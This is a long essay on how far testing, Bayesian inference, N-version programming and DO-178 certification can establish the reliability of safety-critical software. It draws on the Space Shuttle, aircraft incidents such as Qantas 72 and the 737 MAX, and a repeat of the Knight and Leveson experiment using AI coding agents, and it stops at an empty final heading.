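The website collectSPACE's report on an internal NASA study gives slightly higher overall risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. These imply 2.6 expected losses in 25 flights, and one shuttle was lost. If the estimates were right, the chance of losing no more than one was about 25%, so the record is compatible with them.

According to collectSPACE, managers at the time put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 8,000 for the first flight. The engineers were also too optimistic about the early flights, though their figure is close to the final estimate. In an appendix to the presidential commission's *Report on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman quotes a 1985 NASA document, which argued that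 because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

This was partly because NASA had little data to test such beliefs. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that official policy had favoured engineering judgement over numerical probabilities, so the agency had not collected the statistics needed to calculate them. Experience alone did not correct the error either. Hamlin found that the overall risk barely fell during the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes.

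### One error per version

The program became famous through Charles Fishman's 1996 magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff*, which reported one error in each of the three most recent versions, which were each 420,000 lines long. That is 0.0024 errors per thousand lines, hundreds of times fewer than even disciplined organisations usually achieve. Most of each version was old code, however, so this rate is little evidence of how a new program will behave on its first run.

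Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, studied nine releases and found that the average release changed or added about 45,000 lines, roughly 10% of the program. Ogletree (2001), a lead tester on the project, put the usual share at 2% to 3% in *Space Shuttle GPCF*. Dividing one error by the changed lines alone gives 0.02 to 0.12 faults per thousand, which is 10 to 50 times the headline density. Ogletree reported an average below 0.1 faults per thousand changed lines over the previous five years. That is still excellent, and the rate per changed line is a better guide than the headline density to new code from the same team.

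The count also includes only errors found by the time of the article. There had been the least time to find errors in the newest versions, and some of the faults present in 1986 took decades to find.

Each version had also run for far longer than any flight before it carried a crew. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, describes software that ran around the clock in several test and training centres. Managers wanted the predicted number of remaining failures to be below one before they used a version. Schneidewind's model assumes that failures become rarer as testing finds faults and programmers remove them:

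remaining failures = (α / β) × e^(−βt)

Here t is the testing time since the start of the data used, α is the failure rate at that point, and β is how quickly the rate declines. One version met the managers' threshold only after 57 periods of 30 days, or 4.7 years of running time, although several machines could accumulate this in parallel. The threshold was also weaker than it sounds, because an average of one remaining failure still means a 63% chance of at least one if failures are independent. The model also assumes that a version that runs for years without a new failure has none left, but some faults found after Challenger had been in the program for more than five years.

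A large feature that NASA approved in 1999, which filtered hazardous commands to the Shuttle's cargo, was a better late test of new code. It was at least twice the size of any change to that part of the software in 13 years, and one of its modules was three times as complex as any existing one by a standard measure. The code reached the testers with more faults than the project had expected, and the final delivery was two months late. The team kept its full testing period and found many of the faults before release. During testing, the number of faults found stayed close to statistical projections. Ogletree, writing before the feature had flown, warned that it was too early to know whether the checks had been overloaded as well.

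The software also had failures in flight. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, claims that it was "bug free" are untrue, and NASA almost lost expensive hardware because of some errors. Astronauts or ground staff could usually step in because the Shuttle was not fully automatic in orbit. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* reports three software errors in flight over a 12-year period.

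Twenty-five years after the first flight, the Shuttle's software still did not reset its day count at the new year. *YERO Preliminary PRA Analysis*, by Duncan, Wilson and Hamlin, examined the problem when NASA considered a mission that might be in orbit on New Year's Eve 2006. At midnight, the Shuttle's central clock would go from day 365 to day 1, but its computers would go to day 366, and the mismatch would cause an error when they next read the clock.

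## How much testing can prove, 1984 to 2026

Removing the 91% of faults that caused failures least often would have lowered the failure rate of one large IBM product by only 12%. This follows from Edward Adams's 1984 figures, which came from faults that customers reported between 1975 and 1980 (Ladkin 2005, *Taking Software Seriously*). Adams sorted the faults in nine products into eight groups by how often each fault would cause a failure. The first two columns below give the groups for the first product, as Littlewood reproduces them. The third column is each group's share of the faults divided by the time in the first column, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%.

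| Average running time before one such fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

In each of the nine products, between 31% and 34% of the faults were in the rarest group. If testers ran the first product for five years and perfectly repaired each fault as soon as it caused a failure, they would find only about 3% of the faults but cut the failure rate by 60%. Another five years would remove only a further 11% of the original rate, because most of the frequent faults would already be gone.

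Littlewood shows the same slowdown in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, a statistical model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Nearly 12 times as much testing had increased the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold.

These calculations assume that every repair works. A bad repair can make a program much worse, and test results from before the repair would not show this. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only its failure-free running time since the last repair.

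### Hours without a failure

Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of p per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−pt). Engineers who want to show that the rate is below p can choose a test so long that a program with a rate of p would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

If the program passes, the testers have 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p. For 99% confidence, a program with failure rate p must have only a 1% chance of passing, which requires a test of ln 100 / p hours, or about 4.6/p. The same rule works for a program that acts only on demand, with the number of demands in place of hours.

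| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row shows the level usually quoted for the most critical aircraft systems. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but even 10,000 copies would take 34 years. A program whose true rate is just below p will almost always fail the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, a program needs a rate about 28 times lower than p.

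In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

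They then asked whether a reliability growth model, which Shuttle managers used to predict remaining failures, could shorten the testing. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, a flight control program that runs ten times a second would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. For five other programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The prediction also assumes that a curve fitted to six repairs stays accurate for 17 more.

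The limit is much less severe for programs that act rarely and run quickly. If a program handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time would fall from over a million years to about 16 months. They doubted this would help with flight control, where computers handle many inputs every second and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

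### Even odds of lasting as long again

In the same year, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit with a different method, Bayesian inference, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In this method, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. They found that a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

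The result is easy to derive if the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without failure, a rate of λ keeps a weight proportional to e^(−λt), since high rates would probably have caused a failure by then. The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over the weights that remain:

chance of surviving s more hours = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving a ten-hour flight is 1,000/1,010, or 99%. To bring the chance of failing in the next hour down to one in a billion, the program would first have to run for a billion hours without failure. The exact odds depend on the prior. An assessor who favoured low rates by weighting each rate λ by 1/√λ would put the chance of lasting as long again at 71%, but this would hardly help with a target of one in a billion.

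Strong prior confidence in a program can support a much stronger claim, but most of the assurance then comes from that confidence rather than from the test. Suppose an assessor thinks a program is equally likely to have no faults or to fail once in 100,000 hours. A test of 1,000 hours without failure lowers the probability of the faulty version only from 50% to 49.8%, because the faulty version would pass 99% of the time. To put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, the assessor would have to be about 99.99% sure before the test that the program had no faults. Ladkin doubts that anyone can justify such confidence when even very good teams leave one fault in every few thousand lines.

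### What Laplace's rule gives for a first run

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a Bayesian formula for separate trials, such as launches. It starts by treating every chance of failure x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, each value keeps a weight of (1 − x)^n, so the chance that the next trial fails is:

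∫ x(1 − x)^n dx ÷ ∫ (1 − x)^n dx = 1/(n + 2)

This is 1/2 before the first trial, 1/3 after one success, and 1/102, or about 1%, after 100 successes.

The figure of a half is the average of the prior. It uses no information about software, and would be the same for a pocket calculator and a space station. A forecaster with a base rate of 12% would do better to start from that. Giving the base rate as much weight as ten trials of the new system changes the formula to 1.2/(10 + n), which gives 12% for the first trial, 6% after ten successes and 1.1% after 100. The two forecasts differ by a factor of four at the start and are almost the same after 100 successes, so prior evidence matters most for a first run, when the system has no record of its own.

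Earlier tests can count towards n only if they reproduce the conditions of use. If a program has handled 1,000 realistic demands in a simulator, n is close to 1,000 at its first real use. But n is still zero for situations that depend on something the simulator left out.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a prior that misrepresents what an assessor believes can give dangerously optimistic results. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. The method then updates every prior that fits this statement with the test results and reports the most pessimistic result.

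Before any tests, the chance of failure on the first demand could be as high as 10%, because in the worst case the remaining 10% of probability belongs to a program that always fails. A few successful demands rule out that program. After 1,000 successes, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability on a program that fails exactly once in 10,000 demands and 10% on one that fails about once in 900. The second program fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have had a fair chance of passing all 1,000.

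The table compares this with the two other forecasts for the next demand.

| Successful demands so far | Laplace's rule | Prior from a 12% base rate | Worst case, if 90% sure of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 1.1% | 0.049% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.012% | 0.010% |

At 100 demands, the partial prior supports a claim about 20 times stronger than Laplace's rule does. By 10,000 demands it has lost this advantage, and further successes can't lower the worst case below one in 10,000, because the assessor never ruled out a failure rate of exactly that.

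Researchers had solved many special cases of this problem, often with separate methods. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gave an explicit general solution for the chance that a program handles a given number of future demands without failing. The assessor can supply any number of statements of the form "the failure rate lies in this range with this probability", and the solution can take past failures into account. It makes the calculation easier, but the assessor still has to justify each statement. They also caution that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so a result that is conservative for the next 100 demands may not be conservative for a different claim.

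The calculation also assumes that demands succeed or fail independently. Real inputs often resemble the ones just before them, as successive sensor readings do. If tests came in batches of ten nearly identical inputs, 3,000 successes might provide little more evidence than 300. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because a program with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. Their version of the method lets the assessor include doubt about independence in the calculation.

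### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have also tried to get round the limits of testing by combining several programs of modest reliability. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two or more will fail together in about three runs in a trillion. A few million tests of each version could then support a reliability claim too strong to confirm by testing the whole system.

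Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

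Knight and Leveson ran the 27 resulting programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program that had gone through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.07%. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

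The programmers had estimated their own programs' reliability beforehand. The median estimate among the 21 who answered was 95%, but every program handled more than 99% of the inputs correctly. The programmers expected more failures than they got, though they were forecasting how short programs would perform after passing an acceptance test, not on their first run.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form a 180-degree angle. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than to the specification.

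Versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers made different mistakes. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so the versions tend to fail on the same ones, much as two code reviews tend to miss the same hard faults.

The result drew criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered the critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

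The critics argued that students had written the programs casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates had been published. They agreed that the process was not good enough for life-critical software, but they saw no evidence that more testing would remove the shared faults in particular.

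Another objection was that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. Knight and Leveson replied that the 64-page specification in the critics' later experiment was longer because it prescribed the algorithms, which left programmers less choice. The critics also reported that identical faults were rare in that experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults does not show whether failures are independent, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that the critics had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs for it and also rejected independence.

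The reply answers these objections fairly well, but the experiment still used short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the amount of overlap may differ in industry. Voting still helped in the experiment. On average, a vote among three of the versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than a single version. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

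Experiments like this can disprove independence but can't establish it at the low failure rates that aircraft require. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

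Cost was another obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Using 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests.

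Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Having three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Individually, the AI programs failed less often than the students' programs, but a vote among three AI programs failed about three times as often as a vote among three of the students' programs.

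The benefit of voting also varied widely between groups. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, slightly more than the average for a single program. Voting removed almost all failures when the versions had different faults, but did little when two of them shared a fault. Newer models than the ones in this experiment may make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not make their mistakes independent.

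### Reliability levels that tests can support

Many systems can meet a much less strict target than one in a billion. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had about 100,000 lines of code and a simpler hard-wired backup. The original target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. The tests done before licensing did not imitate real demands closely enough to estimate the failure rate directly, and experts judged that the evidence as a whole supported only one in 1,000. Reassessing the rest of the plant showed that this was enough. Showing a rate of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without failure, and researchers ran a statistical test of about this size after licensing.

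Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that even a rough number can improve decisions about safety. For example, a system might fail if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. Suppose C's probability of failure is one in 100,000 and the backup's is one in 100. If engineers assume that the program almost never fails, C seems the weak point. But if they can justify only one in 100 for the program, and the program and backup fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. That is ten times the risk from C, so the engineers should work on the program or its backup first.

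Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also found that the necessary tests could be quick. A simple test setup ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it would take less than eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below one in a million. A program that takes only three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags as input has 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could try them all in under four hours. Testing every input removes the need for statistics, though it can't reveal a fault in the requirements. For software that runs continuously, the equivalent is 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considered barely plausible.

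Running enough tests is often easier than meeting the conditions for drawing statistical conclusions from them. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) supports statistical claims for programs that meet strict requirements. Each run must be independent of earlier ones, the chance of failure must stay constant, and someone must notice every failure. Future use must also have the same mix of inputs as the recorded runs. A protection system that returns to the same starting state after each demand can meet the independence requirement. An operating system usually can't meet all the requirements, even with 100 million hours of failure-free use, because the exact sequence and timing of its inputs will almost never recur.

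They insist on identical inputs because a single difference can matter. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop doing their normal job. That combination may never appear in the maker's records, but a new customer's equipment may produce it from time to time, and the customer would then see repeated failures in a program with a perfect record.

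Unknown dependencies are harder to rule out. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The program did not need location data, and its programmers had tried to avoid relying on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

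## Certification of aircraft software, 1982 to 2026

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must convince regulators that any system failure likely to destroy it is "extremely improbable", which they take to mean less than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

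For hardware, engineers can work towards this target from the measured failure rates of parts, with methods like those in MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*. Suppose an aircraft has two computers and needs only one, and each breaks down on average once in 100,000 hours. Both will break down during the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights. But if nobody checks the spare for 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already broken averages ½ × 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.5%, over that period. The chance of losing both is then about 5 in 100 million per hour, which is 50 times the target, so the spare needs more frequent checks.

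This arithmetic fails for a fault in a program that both computers run, and testing can't establish the failure rate instead, because it would take about three billion failure-free hours. Regulators therefore ask for a level of rigour in how a company develops the software, rather than a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the current standard's warning that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". In practice, the calculation behind a one-in-a-billion claim covers the hardware and treats the software as correct.

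### From DO-178 to DO-178C

The standard is DO-178, which the US aviation body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, the first version, in 1982, prescribed activities centred on documents and tests. DO-178A, a few years later, varied the activities according to how critical the software was. DO-178B, a complete rewrite in 1992, set objectives instead and left developers more freedom in how to meet them.

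An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the code matches its detailed requirements. How many objectives apply depends on the worst effect that a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit on that effect, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 | 71 | 30 |
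| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | No strict limit | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limits apply to the effect on the aircraft, whatever its cause, and not to the software. "With independence" means someone other than the author must do the check. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for 12 more.

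The standard requires traceability throughout. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and then follow the links back. If a requirement has no linked code, something is missing. Code that can't be traced to a requirement may do something nobody asked for, so the developer must explain or remove it.

DO-178C, published in 2011, differed fairly little from DO-178B. Its committee saw no need to make compliance harder and revised the text "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012). Some of the extra objectives come from reorganizing existing ones, as when one objective about plans and standards became two, a change described in Patmos' *DO-178B and DO-178C Differences*. The revision also came with supplements on newer methods, including mathematical proof, and five levels of scrutiny for software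 tools that automate a check.

### The coverage rule for Level A

Developers write DO-178 tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, known as structural coverage. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

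Take a decision of the form "A and (B or C)". Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it to brake, should open if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and there is weight on the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on left | C: weight on right | Reversers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
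| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Tests 1 and 2 alone would meet the Level B requirement, but a program that ignored the right wheels would pass both. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules for when to open the reversers. Two tests rule out all but 64 of these, and four rule out all but 16, one of which is correct.

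One of the 15 wrong rules is "A and exactly one of B or C". A program with this fault passes all four tests with full coverage, but the reversers stay shut whenever both sets of wheels are on the ground, as they are after every normal landing. A sensible tester would try that case anyway, because the requirements call for it. The coverage rule only sets a minimum, and it can't reveal a condition the programmer forgot to write, since there is no code to cover.

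Test coverage also can't show that a requirement is right. On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Daniels and Tudor list one requirement as a contributing factor. The thrust reversers and the spoilers (panels that help slow an aircraft) could open only when both main landing gear legs registered weight, which delayed them after touchdown. Tests with perfect coverage would have confirmed that the program met this requirement.

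### Evidence that certification lowers failure rates

Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, investigators had not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on DO-178B software failing to meet its requirements. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and a fleet of that size would fly a billion hours in about 15 years if each jet flew 2,500 hours a year. If conditions stay the same, a billion hours without such a loss would give 95% confidence that the rate for all the software on an aircraft together is below one per 330 million hours, which no test before service could show.

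However, the claim leaves out injuries, near misses, and accidents in which the program correctly followed a bad requirement. Daniels and Tudor name four such accidents: Warsaw, an A320 at São Paulo in 2007, and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Counting them would give about four accidents per billion hours on the same rough figures. Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, regards the record as sufficient evidence for the standard. Littlewood and Strigini judged in 1993 that this approach fell far short of the assurance needed. The good record since then doesn't refute them, because their objection concerned what anyone could know before an aircraft entered service.

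Because crashes are so rare, Shooman (1996), in *Avionics software problem occurrence rates*, used airworthiness directives, which are US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders that make airlines correct an unsafe condition. Dividing the number of directives about software by the hours flown gives a rate of serious problems, including requirement faults, without waiting for an accident.

A count of directives would include faults that had never caused a failure in flight, though. In 2015 the FAA issued a directive for the Boeing 787 after laboratory tests showed that a counter in the software of its generator controllers would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If all four controllers had started at the same time, they would all have shut down at the same time, and the aircraft would have lost its main electrical power. No aircraft had failed this way. The count would also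 leave out any failure that nobody traced to software.

Neither kind of record compares software developed under strict rules with similar software developed under looser ones. German and Mooney (2001), in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, came closest by comparing programs for British military aircraft using static analysis, in which people and tools examine code without running it. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reports no significant difference between Level A and Level B software in anomalies per thousand lines, although only Level A requires MC/DC testing.

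The choice of language seemed to matter more. Programs in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, programs in Ada averaged 25, and code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that suits automatic checking, had 4. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for Ada, an average program of 100,000 lines would contain about 25 anomalies with safety implications.

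In *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) disputed German's interpretation of these figures. Daniels had led one of the teams that analysed the software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, and recalled that most of it had not yet been through DO-178B's checks. A single contractor wrote the worst program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, for a supplier that had never made safety-critical software. The certification reviewer rejected that program. The anomalies ranged from potentially catastrophic faults to spelling mistakes in documents. The SPARK figure came from one program.

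Daniels accepted in another message in the discussion that some of the software might have completed the process, and other accounts of the project place at least part of the analysis after certification. If Daniels is right about most of the software, the comparison provides little evidence about MC/DC, because many of the programs had not yet had the tests meant to improve them. The comparison would be a weak test of the whole standard in any case. Under DO-178B, Level A had one more objective than Level B and required independence for 11 more, so similar results would suggest only that these extra requirements add little. They would not show how either level compares with ordinary development.

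### What else could explain the record

Nobody has built the same aircraft program with and without DO-178, and aviation differs from most industries in other ways that could account for much of its record. Aircraft makers put a great deal of work into requirements before programmers start. DO-178 starts from the system's requirements, and a separate process covers whether they are safe. Programmers who receive clear and stable requirements would probably make fewer mistakes under any standard.

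Designs are also conservative. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes software Daniels worked on, which raises and lowers the landing gear of the Airbus A380. It held three copies of all critical data, one with every 0 and 1 reversed. The program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. The system also had several redundant channels. Precautions like these stop many wrong internal states from becoming failures, whatever the code's certification level.

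Much of the software on a new aircraft comes from older models, so airlines have already encountered many of the faults that cause frequent trouble. Pilots deal with many of the remaining failures, and some aircraft have backup controls that use different software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) seems to think that backups of some kind are necessary. At a meeting that Daniels or Tudor attended, EASA's representatives said that for flight controls they would not accept a rigorous development process as the only protection against an error that disabled everything at once. Daniels and Tudor object that EASA based this position on a draft it never formally issued. They also cite Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs share faults.

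Airlines can also delay adopting a new software version until others have found its faults. In 2026 a fault became public in an update to the 737 MAX's flight management software, which guides the aircraft along its planned route. Automatic guidance could disengage if the crew changed the route after a missed approach. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that an airline had told Boeing about the fault in November 2024. Southwest and United asked Boeing to deliver new aircraft with an older version. Ostrower's *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (2026) reports that this fault was one of many that had deterred US airlines from adopting the update.

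In October the FAA decided that the fault was not a safety hazard. Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue* explains that pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear. Some people in the industry worried about the extra work for a crew already busy at low altitude. Certification did not prevent a surprise in the update's first use, and the protection came from pilots and from airlines that preferred a version with more operating experience.

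Industry is pressing for such experience to count towards certification. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime studied the question for the FAA in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (2016). Daniels and Tudor are sceptical, and give the example of a program that works 65,535 times in a row and then fails because a counter returns to zero. Running a million copies for an hour each would also not show what happens in the second hour. The 787's generator fault was of this kind, since no amount of flying would have revealed it in aircraft that mechanics regularly powered down.

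### Malaysia Airlines 124 and Qantas 72

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its nose pitched up. The aircraft rose to about 41,000 feet, and its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, which set off the stall warning. The crew regained control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

The 777 measured its motion with a unit containing six accelerometers, so that the unit could keep working if one failed. One had failed in 2001, and the unit had stopped using it. The design allowed airlines to leave such a unit in service, and the failed accelerometer was still there four years later when a second one failed. The program then excluded the second accelerometer but began using the first again. It had stored a record of the first failure but did not check that record when it started up. The flight computers and the autopilot acted on the false readings.

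Two hardware failures triggered the incident, but redundancy would have covered them if the software had handled them properly. Australian investigators found that the software had contained the fault since its original certification. Certification tests had missed it because it had no effect until two parts failed with a restart in between. The FAA ordered airlines to return to an earlier version of the program, in which the fault did not have this effect.

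On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 twice pitched nose-down while cruising off Western Australia, injuring 119 people, 12 of them seriously. One of its three air data units had begun to send brief false values. Among other errors, it labelled altitude as angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

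If the angle from one unit spiked away from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the current reading. If a second spike was present at that moment, they accepted it as genuine. The program did what its designers had specified, so this was a requirement fault. The hardware had also malfunctioned, though investigators never found out why. Airbus's safety assessment had not considered repeated spikes with this timing.

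This was the only known case in about 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s. At that rate, 10,000 hours of realistic testing would have had about a 1 in 2,800 chance of revealing the problem. The rate is still about 36 times the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, but that limit covers only catastrophic conditions, and the crew landed the aircraft safely.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

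Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack became too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later, until they lost control. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the software met its requirements, but that the requirements were unsafe if the sensor failed.

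A failed sensor set off each accident, but the larger mistake was in Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. During development, it also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without fully reassessing the effect of repeated activations.

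The assessment determines how rigorously a company must develop the software, so a mistake there can affect all the later work. But developing the MCAS code to Level A would not have prevented the crashes by itself, because the extra tests would have shown more thoroughly that the code did what Boeing had specified. A catastrophic rating might still have helped by making it much harder to justify a design that relied on one sensor.

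### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

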